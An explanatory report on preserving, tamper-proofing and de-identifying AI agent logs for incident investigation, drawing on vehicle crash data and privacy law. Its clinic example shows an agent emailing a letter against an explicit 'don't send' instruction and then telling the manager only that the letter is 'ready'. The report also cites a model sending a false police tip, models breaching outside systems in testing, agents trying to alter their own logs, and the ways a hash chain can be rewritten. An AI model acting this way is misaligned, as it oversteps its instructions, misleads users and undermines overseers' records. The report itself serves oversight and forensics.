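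Cruise had the facts before it filed, so the Frontier Model Forum's concern that short deadlines produce unreliable reports doesn't explain this omission. Most of the form's fixed fields wouldn't have exposed it. A company could correctly enter the date, the location and that its car had struck a pedestrian, but leave the worst part out of the narrative. A state AI report, with its short plain description, makes such an omission at least as easy.

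An event data recorder might have missed the dragging as well. The required speed readings end at the moment of impact, and a pedestrian is usually too light to cause the 8 km/h change in speed that triggers the recorder. A 1,600 kg car that hits a 70 kg person at 40 km/h loses less than 2 km/h from the impact itself. Investigators needed the taxi's video, which Cruise held.

Some commenters on the order's renewal in 2026 wanted independent checks on companies' reports. NHTSA replied that verifying reports first would delay them, and that it investigates where necessary without relying entirely on companies' accounts. The Cruise case supports the agency's view that a first report should be the start of an inquiry. But it also suggests that investigators should obtain the original recordings early, before they accept a company's summary.

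### Comparing the records

The table sets typical vehicle data beside the logs of an AI model or agent.

| | Vehicle crash data | Model logs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Fixed fields, mostly numbers | Free text, tool results and reasoning traces |
| Trigger | A physical event, such as an impact or an airbag firing | Someone, or a classifier, has to recognize harm |
| Period | Seconds | Minutes, hours or weeks |
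| System involved | One vehicle | One of many copies of the same model |
| Other evidence | Wreckage, injuries, witnesses, police reports | Often little outside the companies' servers |
| Most private content | Location and driving behaviour | Users' own words and documents |

Speed means the same thing in every make of car, so researchers can compare thousands of crashes by computer. Fixed fields could also record that drafting failed in the clinic session, the filter allowed an email, and the email went out. A regulator could count that sequence across many companies. But somebody would have to read the manager's request to record that the email was unwanted.

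The nearest software equivalent of a crash trigger is a tool call with effects outside the session, such as sending an email, deleting a file or logging in to another company's system. The scaffolding could automatically preserve the surrounding records whenever an agent made such a call. This would save many harmless sessions, because agents routinely send emails, and it would miss harm done by words alone, such as bad medical advice. But it wouldn't depend on anyone noticing the harm first, so it could capture actions like the false tip to the Philadelphia police, which Anthropic took about two months to detect.

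Choosing how long a period to save is harder. NHTSA could base its 20 seconds on a study of how crashes develop, but no comparable study exists for AI incidents. The permission behind the clinic letter was two days old, and text planted in an agent's memory could be much older. A deployment record partly solves this problem because it preserves slow changes without requiring weeks of conversations to be saved.

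After a crash, investigators can secure and examine the car. After an AI incident, the developer has to find out whether other copies of the model are doing the same thing, which may mean searching the logs of thousands of users who were not involved. A single AI incident can therefore raise privacy questions for far more people than a single crash does.

Outside evidence makes it harder to hide a crash. NHTSA compares companies' reports with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints. For the clinic letter, the mail provider's record would confirm that the email was sent, but not that the manager had asked only for a draft. If the supplier lost or altered its log, the manager's memory might be the only other evidence of that instruction.

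Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a car's event recorder belong to the car's owner or lessee, and others can obtain them only under exceptions listed in the act. The user of a hosted AI model can often see the conversation but has no copy of the complete log. Private details are also easier to remove from vehicle data. Before publishing crash reports, NHTSA removes the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number and the day of the month. These details are in known fields, whereas a patient's name can appear anywhere in a conversation with a model.

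### Where the contrast weakens

These differences are largest when model logs are compared with data from an ordinary car. Automated cars have multiple cameras and sensors, so their operators often have extensive recordings of a crash almost immediately. The video can show the faces of bystanders who never agreed to be recorded, much as an agent's log can contain correspondence from people who have never used the model. In both cases, the company under investigation may hold the best evidence, as Cruise did.

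A fault in one automated car can also be present in others. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise recalled its fleet of 950 cars to change how the software responded to collisions. Any of them might have tried to pull over in the same circumstances, just as every clinic with the same configuration might have had its letters sent.

The behavior of software that learns from examples is also hard to explain in cars. A recording may show that a vision system labelled a pedestrian as a shadow, and engineers can replay the images to see whether the error recurs. They may still be unable to tell which feature of the image, or which gap in the training data, caused it. But they can check the label against the physical scene in the car's records, while there may be no independent standard for checking a model's interpretation of an ambiguous request.

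An AI developer has more in common with a robotaxi company than with an ordinary carmaker, because the developer and the robotaxi company can both run many copies of the same software and collect detailed logs from each. But the robotaxi company must report many minor collisions to regulators, while the developer may not have to report an incident as serious as the Hugging Face breach.

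## How long logs are kept and how alteration is detected

An impact triggers a car's event data recorder to save its data, but AI developers usually delete logs on a schedule, whether or not anyone has noticed that something went wrong. The log of the clinic letter might still exist when the insurer replies and be gone a month later. If it survives, an investigator also needs a way to check that nobody has edited it.

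### Retention periods

How long a developer keeps a conversation depends mostly on the kind of account. The table lists terms that three developers published in 2025. The developers revise these terms often, so an investigator should look up the version in force on the day of the incident.

| Developer | Consumer accounts | Business use through the programming interface | Zero data retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
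| OpenAI | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | For approved customers |
| Anthropic | Up to five years if the user allows training; otherwise until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | By agreement |
| Google | 18 months by default; up to 72 hours if the user turns off saved activity | 55 days | For some cloud customers |

Some records last longer. Anthropic's terms let it keep conversations for up to two years if it had flagged them for breaking its usage policy, and Google could keep chats for up to three years if human reviewers had read them. Neither exception helps much with an incident nobody has noticed, since the conversation may never have been flagged or reviewed.

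The EU AI Act requires both the providers of high-risk systems and the businesses using them to keep logs for at least six months. It sets no such minimum for the logs of general-purpose models. Under Commitment 9 of the Code of Practice, companies keep the information they gather about a serious incident for at least five years, but this doesn't stop them from deleting the original conversation before anyone connects it with harm.

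The delays of 2026 show why it matters how long logs are kept. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*, an Anthropic model sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police learned of it on 7 October. The figures below for OpenAI and Google come from the Mitiga executive's TechRadar article, and the dates for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests come from Anthropic.

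| Event | Delay | After 30 days | After 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days to detection, 81 to notification | Gone | 9 days left at notification |
| Breach in Australia involving OpenAI | 84 days to notification | Gone | 6 days left |
| Gemini's breach of three companies | About four months to confirmation | Gone | Gone |
| Anthropic's earliest test incidents, in April | 84 to 113 days to the start of its review | Gone | Gone if before 24 April |

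These events happened in training or testing, where customer deletion terms don't apply, so for the developers the 30-day column is hypothetical and shows what could have happened to the evidence in a business customer's session. The 90-day column matters more for the victims, because the Mitiga executive describes 90 days as a typical retention period for companies' own logs. Records kept for six months would have survived all four delays.

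Anthropic found the incidents in its tests only because it still had the transcripts. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports that the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found six, across three incidents, in which a model had reached outside systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not detected anything themselves. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, those April intrusions might never have been discovered.

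Businesses that use AI often have weaker records than they think. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026), an incident responder describes clients who spend three days looking for logs and then discover they never stored them. Firewall records of connections to AI services are usually the first to disappear, and they are often the clearest evidence of what data left the company and when.

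CISA's August guidance for US federal agencies is a more useful target. According to Help Net Security, the guidance sets a baseline of six months in searchable storage and a year in retrievable storage. Keeping every AI conversation that long would be hard to justify given the privacy concerns, but the case is stronger for records of tool calls that affected outside systems.

### Incident holds

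An incident hold is an instruction to stop routine deletion of particular records because an investigation may need them. Companies already issue similar instructions for lawsuits, called litigation holds.

A hold on deleting logs has to start before anyone knows what caused the event. If a customer complains 25 days after an event and the log is deleted after 30, the developer has five days to start a hold. Reasonable triggers include a credible complaint, an alert from a monitor, a notice from another company or a request from an authority. Software could also start a short hold automatically when an agent tries to get past a restriction, and staff could extend it or let it lapse.

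In the clinic case, the hold should cover session c-4471, the filter's decisions, the mail provider's record of the email and the configuration in force. It should also cover other sessions in which drafting failed and an email followed, which would show whether the fault was widespread. The supplier can find those sessions by searching for the sequence of tool calls, without reading anyone's letter. Under a zero-retention contract, only the supplier would have a copy of the conversation to preserve.

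Data minimisation, the principle that a company should keep only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, restricts the use of holds. A hold therefore needs a defined scope, a short list of people with access and a review date. Staff can start with a broad hold on the first day and release the unaffected sessions once they know which version and tools were involved.

Deletion requests are harder to handle. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their data erased, with exceptions that include data a company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. A company that keeps a log because a regulator has lawfully demanded it can rely on the legal-obligation exception, but one that keeps it for a voluntary near-miss report may not be able to. People who never used the AI system may also have the right to erasure. In the clinic case,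 both the manager and the patient, Ruth Ellery, would have it.

A legal hold can be very broad. In May 2025, a US federal court hearing The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted themselves. The duty to keep new output ended that September. An incident hold should rarely need to be nearly that broad, because a developer can usually narrow down the affected sessions by version, tool and date.

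### What the October practices preserve

The practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published in October 2026 list the evidence to preserve after an agent incident in training or testing. According to the National Law Review, the list includes:

- the model's weights and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training
- the environments in which the agent ran
- logs from the network and from the sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain the agent
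- actions and tool calls that the controls rejected
- time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs from which an investigator can reconstruct the agent's steps, tool calls and reasoning traces

Checkpoints let investigators run the same test on earlier versions of a model and find roughly when in training a behaviour appeared. Rejected tool calls show what an agent attempted before it succeeded. If a log recorded only successful actions, an agent that got through on its fortieth try would look the same as one that met no barrier.

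The agencies ask companies to preserve the weights, environments and rejected calls only as far as the investigation requires. This fits data minimisation reasonably well, and training and test runs should contain less customer data than ordinary use. But the practices can also apply to businesses that deploy agents, where the same list would include a great deal of private material. The National Law Review sensibly advises reconciling the list with retention schedules, litigation holds and privacy duties before an incident happens.

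The practices also say that agents must not be able to reach or interfere with monitors and logs. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face case did try to alter their own records. The Vanguard USA reports that companies should have shutdown policies for when a monitor fails or is tampered with.

### How a hash chain works

Tamper-resistant storage makes a log hard to change, while a tamper-evident log lets other people detect a change. Tamper-evident logs usually use a hash chain.

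A hash function turns any piece of data into a short code of fixed length, called a hash. Changing one character of the data gives a completely different hash. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash. A hash chain calculates the hash of each record together with the hash before it:

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || e_i)

Here e_i is the record, h_(i-1) is the previous hash, H is the hash function, and || means joining the two end to end.

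Take three events from the clinic session and give each a three-digit code: 412 for "drafting failed", 305 for "email sent" and 118 for "reply to manager". To keep the arithmetic short, let H divide the joined number by 997 and keep the remainder. This toy function would be useless for security, but it links the records in the same way as a real one. Starting from h_0 = 000:

- h_1 = H(000412) = 412
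- h_2 = H(412305) = 544
- h_3 = H(544118) = 753

Now suppose an employee of the supplier changes the second record from 305 to 306, the code for "draft saved".

| Record | Original code | Stored hash | Code after the change | Recalculated hash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 412 | 412 | 412 | 412 |
| 2 | 305 | 544 | 306 | 545 |
| 3 | 118 | 753 | 118 | 756 |

An investigator who recalculates the chain gets 545 for the second record, but the log has 544. If the employee also replaces that hash, the mismatch moves to the third record, where the investigator gets 756 and the log has 753.

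But the employee can also replace the third hash, which makes the whole log consistent again. The formula is public, so anyone who controls the entire log can rewrite it from the altered record onwards. The only sign would be that the chain now ends in 756 instead of 753. If the clinic had received the original number on the day of the incident, it could prove that the log had changed.

Cutting off the end of a log is even easier. If someone deletes the third record, the remaining chain is still valid and ends at 544, so an investigator would need another source to know that a third record had existed.

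A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when it was written. If the scaffolding had logged "draft saved" when the email went out, the hashes would have been 412, 545 and 756, and every later check would have passed.

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, tested some of these weaknesses by tampering with a log of 10,000 events at ten positions. A chain alone detected edits and deletions at nine of the ten positions but missed them at the last event, which has no later record to check it against. The 90% detection rate depends on the positions they chose, and an attacker who changed only the last record would have gone undetected every time.

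### Agent recorders proposed in 2026

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder deals with the last event by grouping records into batches of 100. It builds a Merkle tree from each batch by hashing the records in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash, called the root, remains. An investigator can check one record against the root with about seven other hashes, without seeing the other 99 records. In the test, adding these batches raised detection of edits and deletions to 100%.

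The recorder then publishes each root on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single company can rewrite. Publishing a hash outside the operator's control is called anchoring. In the tests, only anchoring exposed a fork, in which an operator keeps two internally consistent versions of a log and shows each to different people.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' measurements, the full system added only about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes per event to plain logging. They report the addition as about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but those figures include the 20 microseconds and 272 bytes that plain logging already took. At the fees they assumed, anchoring 100,000 events would cost about $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of Ethereum, or $6,885 on Ethereum itself.

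Larger batches reduce overhead but leave more of the log unprotected before the next root is published. At one event a second, the gap between roots is under two minutes for a batch of 100 and about 17 minutes for a batch of 1,000.

Nearly all of these results come from synthetic workloads. The only real data was 38 events from five runs of a coding agent, which the researchers used only to check the overhead. To test how easily an investigator could find evidence, they planted the failures and wrote the searches themselves. A text search for safeguard checks returned 79 events, of which one was relevant, while a search of structured fields returned only the relevant event. Real investigators wouldn't know in advance what to search for, so the advantage of structured fields would probably be smaller in practice.

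Cost is a poor reason to leave out tamper evidence, but a blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that write-once storage with a hash chain is enough for internal audits, and that parties who have agreed on an auditor may do better with a timestamping service or a shared log. A developer and its regulator are in a similar position. If the developer sent the regulator its latest hash once a day, it could not secretly change any entry more than a day old.

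The recorder also leaves out reasoning traces, on the grounds that they raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns and that model providers may forbid customers to log them. The October practices call for companies to keep these traces. For the clinic letter, this design would preserve the email but lose the only record of the reason the model gave for sending it.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) proposes anchoring only selected events. High-impact events, such as approvals and permission changes, might be anchored immediately, while routine messages would wait for a periodic batch. The paper presents no performance or security tests. The proposal's central weakness, which the paper acknowledges, is that a compromised logging system could suppress the real message and anchor a harmless substitute. An anchor also proves only that a record existed by a certain time,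 so the order of anchors may differ from the order in which agents acted.

Seyedkazemi Ardebili's NovaFabric stores each run as a folder of files and can export a signed evidence bundle for an auditor. The signature shows which key signed the bundle, and the verifier separately rates how trustworthy the identity behind that key is. The verifier can therefore report a bundle as intact but untrusted. This distinction is helpful because anyone can create a key and sign a false log with it. A companion paper evaluated an earlier release, but later changes to the sealing method have not had the same evaluation.

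Hardware attestation instead checks whether the operator ran the model it claims to have run. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (Sokolov, 2026) uses a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that measures software as it loads and signs the result. The chip's signature also covers a hash of the agent's recorded outcome and a fresh random number from the checker, so nobody can attach an old signature to a new outcome.

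In Sokolov's experiment, the checker accepted a valid record and detected a changed model measurement, a reused signature and a forged outcome. But the experiment used a software emulation of the chip, a synthetic agent record and a made-up code in place of the model's measurement. It therefore shows that the protocol can work, but not how secure it would be on real hardware. Even with a real chip, investigators would have to trust its manufacturer.

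The designs cover different gaps:

| Problem | Hash chain alone | Chain with hashes held elsewhere | Hardware attestation added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old record edited | Detected unless the attacker recalculates the later hashes | Detected | Detected |
| Log cut short or rewritten | Missed | Detected up to the last outside copy | No further help |
| False record at the source | Missed | Missed | Detected only if altered software caused it |
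| Action never recorded | Missed | Missed | Harder to arrange if the chip also checks the logging software |
| Different model from the one claimed | Missed | Missed | Detected if the chip measured the model file |

For false or missing entries, the mail provider's own record is still the better check.

### Deleting content without breaking the chain

Suppose Ruth Ellery has a valid claim to have her details erased. If the supplier deletes them from a record in an ordinary hash chain, that record no longer matches its hash, so a legitimate deletion looks like tampering.

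One solution is to keep the content outside the chain. The supplier encrypts the letter, stores it separately and puts only a hash of it in the chain. To erase the letter, the supplier destroys the encryption key, a method called cryptographic erasure. The encrypted text may remain in storage, but nobody can read it, and the chain still verifies because the hash hasn't changed.

Destroying an encryption key makes a log unreadable only if every copy of the key is gone, including those in backups. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, software derives a separate key for each event from a key for the whole batch, so an operator can give an auditor access to three events out of a thousand. But deleting one event's key doesn't make that event unreadable, because anyone with the batch key can calculate the event's key again. The operator also has to destroy or replace the batch key without losing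 the other events in the batch.

The remaining hash can also give information away. If it covers only a date of birth, someone could hash all 36,500 or so dates in the past century and see which one matches. To prevent this, the supplier can add a long random value, called a salt, before hashing:

c_i = H(s_i || content_i)

The chain then contains c_i in place of the content. While the supplier still has the salt s_i and the content, an investigator can check both against c_i. Once the supplier deletes both, nobody can test a guess at the content, because that requires the salt. Each record needs its own secret salt, because anyone who still held a shared one could keep testing guesses.

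Neither method is certain to satisfy privacy law. The chain may still contain the time, the session code and the name of the tool, and someone with a clinic's appointment book could link those to one patient. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that compliance with the GDPR depends on the jurisdiction, on how easily someone could link the remaining data to a person, and on the company's retention policy. They do not claim that erasing keys is legally sufficient.

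Erasure also makes the record useless for finding causes. Investigators can still use the chain to verify that the clinic session had a second event and that nobody has moved it, but they can no longer see what the letter contained or what the manager asked for. Before destroying a key, the system should therefore check for an active incident hold, and if there is one, a person should decide whether it justifies refusing the erasure request.

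## How users' identities are removed from logs

The supplier can protect Ruth Ellery by destroying the key to her letter, but then investigators won't have the letter. An incident report usually needs a log that shows what the agent did but not whose letter it sent. De-identification means removing or changing data so that others can no longer readily recognise a person in it. How much the supplier has to remove or change depends on the law and on who will receive the log.

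### Pseudonymous or anonymous

The EU's GDPR applies to personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable living person. It generally still applies to pseudonymised data, which can be linked back to a person using separately held information, but not to anonymised data, from which people can no longer be identified.

Pseudonymisation replaces identifying details so that nobody can connect the data to a person without additional information, which the supplier has to keep separately and protect. If the supplier changes "Ruth Ellery" to "P1" throughout the log and keeps a list showing who P1 is, it has pseudonymised the log. The log is still personal data in the supplier's hands, so retention limits and erasure rights still apply.

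Anonymisation means that nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Deleting the list doesn't necessarily make the log anonymous, because the policy number or the details of the surgery might still identify the patient.

Under the HIPAA privacy rules for American health records, a health care provider can de-identify records using the "safe harbor" method. The provider removes 18 listed kinds of identifier, including names, policy numbers and all parts of a date except the year, and must not know of a way to identify the patient from what remains. Alternatively, an expert can certify that the risk of identification is very small. The list is easier to follow than the GDPR's test, but an unusual detail that isn't on it can still identify someone.

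### The SRB ruling

In September 2025, the EU's highest court clarified whether a pseudonymised file is still personal data once it reaches someone who doesn't have the key. The case, EDPS v SRB, began after the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017 and the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from its former shareholders and creditors. As datenschutz notizen's *Pseudonymised data not always personal according to the latest CJEU judgement* recounts, the SRB replaced their names with random codes that only it could link back to them, then passed comments to the accounting firm Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees privacy in EU institutions, found that the SRB had failed to tell people it was sharing their comments.

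The court's main holdings, according to Jones Day's *CJEU Clarifies Scope of Personal Data in EDPS v SRB Decision* (2025), were:

- A personal opinion necessarily relates to the person who holds it.
- Pseudonymised data is not always personal data from the recipient's point of view.
- The duty to inform people applies when the organisation collects their data.

Data is personal for a recipient if the recipient can reasonably identify the person, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies the Concept of Personal Data*. The court's ruling was on the privacy regulation for EU institutions, but it also matters for companies because the GDPR defines personal data and pseudonymisation identically, according to Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation*.

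The same de-identified clinic log could therefore be personal data for one holder and not for another.

| Holder | Possible way to identify the patient |
| --- | --- |
| Supplier | The list or key that links codes to people |
| Clinic | Its appointment book |
| Insurer | The letter in its inbox |
| Regulator | Probably none, unless it can obtain the key |
| Member of the public | Unusual details combined with a web search |

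Whether the regulator holds personal data is less clear than the table suggests. In an earlier case, Breyer (2016), the court held that the means a holder is reasonably likely to use to identify someone can include legal channels for obtaining the missing information. A regulator with the power to demand the supplier's key might therefore hold personal data even if it never used that power. Treating every incident log as personal data would be safer than deciding separately for each one.

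The ruling also means that a developer that expects to send pseudonymised logs to an authority should tell users so when it collects their data, even if the authority will be unable to identify them. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed adding a similar recipient-based test to the GDPR.

### Dropping fields and replacing identifiers

The simplest method is to leave out whole fields. An investigator of the clinic letter doesn't need the manager's billing address or the login token from her browser, so dropping such fields should come first. But this doesn't remove names inside the request or the letter.

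Investigators need to know which records belong to the same person, so some identifiers have to stay in the logs in one form or another. A plain hash of each email address would have the same weakness as a hashed date of birth, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash them all and look for matches in the logs.

A keyed hash prevents this by adding a secret:

code = HMAC(K, address)

HMAC is a standard way of combining a secret key K with data in a hash. The same address always gives the same code while the key stays the same, so an investigator can follow one user through a log. Without K, an outsider can't test guesses. (The salts used for erasable records wouldn't work here, because each record has its own salt and the same address would get a different code every time.)

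Anyone who holds the key K can still identify the users, so this method is pseudonymisation. If the supplier uses a new key for each incident, recipients can't link one person's appearances across reports. If it uses the same key all year, a regulator can see that one customer has had five incidents, but the regulator also gradually builds up a profile of that customer. A new key for each incident is the better default for reports that explain single events.

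### Names in free text

Software that masks names and other identifiers in free text usually combines fixed patterns with a trained model. Patterns work well for email addresses and policy numbers, which have a predictable form. The model uses context to classify ambiguous words such as "Rose", which can be a person's name, a colour or a flower. Microsoft's open-source tool Presidio combines the two approaches.

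People usually judge a de-identification tool by the share of identifiers it finds, but a tool that finds a high share can still leave identifiers in many transcripts. If a transcript has 50 identifiers and the tool has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 60%.

| Detection rate per identifier | Transcripts fully cleaned | Transcripts per 1,000 with at least one identifier left |
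| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 8% | 923 |
| 99% | 61% | 395 |
| 99.9% | 95% | 49 |
| 99.98% | 99% | 10 |

To clean 99% of these transcripts fully, the tool could miss only about one identifier in 5,000.

In real logs, misses are correlated. A tool that doesn't recognise "Ellery" as a surname will probably miss it throughout the log. Misses therefore cluster in fewer transcripts, and more transcripts come out fully clean than the table suggests. But the failures repeatedly expose people with unusual names, who are also the easiest to find.

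Published detection rates for tools that find identifiers may not apply to agent logs. Two standard test collections for these tools consist of court judgments and patient records, whereas an agent's log mixes conversation with code, error messages and file paths. A name in a path such as /patients/ellery_r/ looks different from a name in a sentence. A developer should therefore have people mark every identifier in a sample of its own logs and count how many the tool misses. Showing that the miss rate is low requires a large sample. If the tool finds all of 300 identifiers, the developer can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 5,000, it would need about 15,000 identifiers without a miss.

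Masking can also remove too much. A cautious tool might hide the name of a drug, software library or newspaper because it resembles a person's name. A tool can achieve a low miss rate by masking almost everything, so a useful test must also count the harmless words it hides.

### Coarsening times and places

A log can identify someone without containing a name. In a town of 10,000 people whose births are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex, so about 84% of residents would have a combination that no one else in town shares. If a report gives the decade of birth instead of the date, there are only 16 combinations, with about 625 people in each.

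k-anonymity turns this idea into a rule. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of indirect identifiers, such as age, sex and place, is shared by at least k people in it. With k = 10, nobody can use those details to narrow a record down to fewer than ten people.

K-anonymity works best for tables with a few fixed columns. It doesn't protect a detail that everyone in a group shares. If all ten people in a group had a second knee operation, anyone who knows that Ruth Ellery is in the group learns that she had one, without finding her record. It is also hard to decide which details count as indirect identifiers, because almost anything in a conversation might. Nearly every long conversation is unique, so making a collection of them k-anonymous would mean removing most of the text.

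Times are easier to handle in an incident log. Someone with access to the mail records could use the exact time of the clinic's email to find the letter, but someone investigating the agent rarely needs the time of day. The supplier can replace 09:14:02 with zero and record every later event in seconds from the start. It can replace the date with "two days after the release that allowed the agent to send email", which is also more useful for finding the cause.

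### Paraphrasing

A model can rewrite a conversation to remove revealing details and the writer's style while keeping the meaning. *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab et al.) describes an adversarial version in which one model guesses the writer's age, location and other attributes from the text, another rewrites the passages that revealed them, and the cycle repeats. This can remove clues that a search for names would miss, such as a remark about the local tram.

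Paraphrasing an incident log is risky because small changes in wording can alter the finding. The manager wrote "Don't send it, I want to check it first." If a paraphrase changed this to "Please prepare a letter for review," the prohibition would be lost, and an investigator might conclude that the agent had received a vague request. Re-running the model on the paraphrase would also test a different input from the one that caused the incident.

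The supplier could reasonably paraphrase background material, such as the surgeon's notes, if nothing in it affected what the agent did. It should change only the identifiers in instructions, tool calls and error messages.

### Summaries and counts

Anthropic's Clio avoids releasing individual conversations altogether. Tamkin and colleagues describe the system in *Clio* (2024). It lets Anthropic's staff study how people use Claude without reading the chats, and it works in roughly this order:

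1. A model describes each conversation in a few general terms, such as its topic, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups conversations with similar descriptions.
3. A model writes a title and summary for each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups that contain too few users or conversations.
5. A model checks the remaining summaries for private information.

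A system like this could have found a group of sessions in which agents emailed documents after a drafting tool failed, a pattern no single clinic could see. But the minimum group size would hide the first such incident, and a summary of a hundred sessions wouldn't show whether the instruction not to send reached the model in any one of them. The system's privacy protections also depend largely on models following instructions, so they aren't mathematically guaranteed.

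Differential privacy does provide such a guarantee. The idea is that a published result should be almost equally likely whether or not any one person's data was included. Formally, a randomised method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for any set of results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

In differential privacy, a smaller value of the parameter ε gives stronger privacy. The usual method for a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution. If each person can change the count by at most one, the noise has a typical size of 1/ε.

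Suppose version A of the supplier's model sent 40 unwanted letters over six months, at most one per person, and the supplier wants to publish that count with ε = 0.5. The noise added to the count has an average size of 2 and is smaller than 6 about 95% of the time, so the published figure will usually be between 34 and 46, which is accurate enough to show a problem. If one clinic could account for five of the letters, protecting the whole clinic would require five times as much noise. Each further release from the same data also weakens the privacy guarantee.

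Differential privacy is nearly useless for describing a single event. A true count of one could come out as anything from −5 to 7. The method works even less well for written accounts, because its definition requires almost the same output whether or not the clinic's session exists, while an accurate report of what happened at the clinic depends entirely on that session. Some researchers apply differential privacy to text by randomly replacing words, but this might change "don't send" to "now send", which makes it unsuitable for evidence. Differential privacy is much better suited to the yearly statistics that California, New York and Illinois plan to publish than to the incident reports behind them.

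### Re-identifying people with language models

In August 2006, the internet company AOL released the search queries of 650,000 users without their names, and two New York Times reporters identified one of them from her searches. The case has long been a good example for opponents of releasing de-identified text. In 2006, someone had to take an interest in a particular user and spend hours identifying them.

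Language models can now identify people from pseudonymous text, work that would have taken a human investigator hours. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent full internet access and asked it to identify people from pseudonymous profiles or conversations alone. The people were users of the technology forum Hacker News and participants in Anthropic Interviewer, a project in which an AI system interviewed professionals about their work. The agent identified people in both groups with high precision, meaning that when it named someone, it was usually right.

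The researchers also tested an attack without web search, in which the attacker has two collections of text and tries to find the people who appear in both. A model first extracts identifying details, such as a job or a city. The system converts these details into numerical representations and uses them to search the other collection for similar people. A model then compares the best candidates in detail and rejects false matches. In one test, the system linked Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. Earlier attacks, such as one on Netflix film ratings, needed structured data, but this one works on ordinary writing.

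An agent can have high precision and still fail to identify most people. An attacker who names ten people out of a thousand and gets nine right has 90% precision but has identified fewer than 1% of them. Hacker News users also leave years of posts, far more than the seven records in the clinic's log. The Anthropic Interviewer participants are a closer comparison, because each was interviewed about their own work. The project covered 1,250 professionals, and Anthropic published the dataset in December 2025. A month later, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) also reported re-identifying participants.

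The clinic letter shows how a few harmless details could together identify someone. Suppose a published report mentions a woman in her sixties, in the town of 10,000, who needed a second knee operation. The town has about 625 women in their sixties. If one in a hundred had such an operation that year, about six people fit the description. A fundraising page or local newspaper article could then identify her, and an agent can search for one with little effort.

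The GDPR's test for whether data is anonymous depends on cost, time and available technology, so data that was anonymous when a company published it may become identifiable as models improve and make searches cheaper. A company can't recall a published log, but before releasing it, the company can try to re-identify people in it with the kind of web-searching agent that *AgentDoxx* (2026) and *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) study. If the agent identifies anyone, the company has a very good reason not to publish the log, although failing to identify anyone doesn't prove that the log is safe.

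### The clinic letter without the patient

The supplier can de-identify the clinic log quite thoroughly without losing the explanation. In the version below, the supplier replaced session code c-4471 with a new code and withheld the text of the letter and the surgeon's notes.

| No. | Seconds from start | Event | Content |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | User prompt, passed to the model unchanged | "Draft a letter asking the insurer to cover OPERATION for PATIENT-1, born DATE-1, policy NUMBER-1. Don't send it, I want to check it first." |
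| 2 | 4 | Tool call: open_patient_file | PATIENT-1. Result: NOTES-1; insurer's address, ADDRESS-1 |
| 3 | 47 | Tool call: save_draft | LETTER-1 to ADDRESS-1. Result: error, drafts unavailable |
| 4 | 50 | Reasoning trace | "Drafts are unavailable. The insurer needs this letter to approve the operation, so I'll email it." |
| 5 | 51 | Mail filter | Checked the proposed email. Allowed: recipient on file |
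| 6 | 52 | Tool call: send_email | LETTER-1 to ADDRESS-1. Result: accepted for delivery |
| 7 | 55 | Reply to user | "The letter to the insurer is ready." |

Consistent labels let an investigator follow the same detail across records. Because ADDRESS-1 appears in records 2, 3 and 6, an investigator can see that the agent used the address from the patient's file and didn't send the letter to a stranger. If the supplier had replaced every address with "REDACTED", the investigator couldn't have ruled out that the letter went to a stranger.

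Several other details have to survive:

- **The order of events.** If the email came before the drafting error, the broken tool couldn't have triggered it.
- **The intervals.** Only a second passed between the filter's decision and the email, which makes it very unlikely that a person reviewed the letter in between.
- **Tool names.** Replacing both save_draft and send_email with "mail tool" would hide the change from drafting to sending.
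- **Error codes and messages.** "Drafts unavailable" suggests a fault in the drafting service, while "access denied" would suggest a permission problem. If an error message includes a patient's name, the supplier should mask the name and keep the rest.
- **The instruction not to send.** Without it, the log no longer contains an incident.

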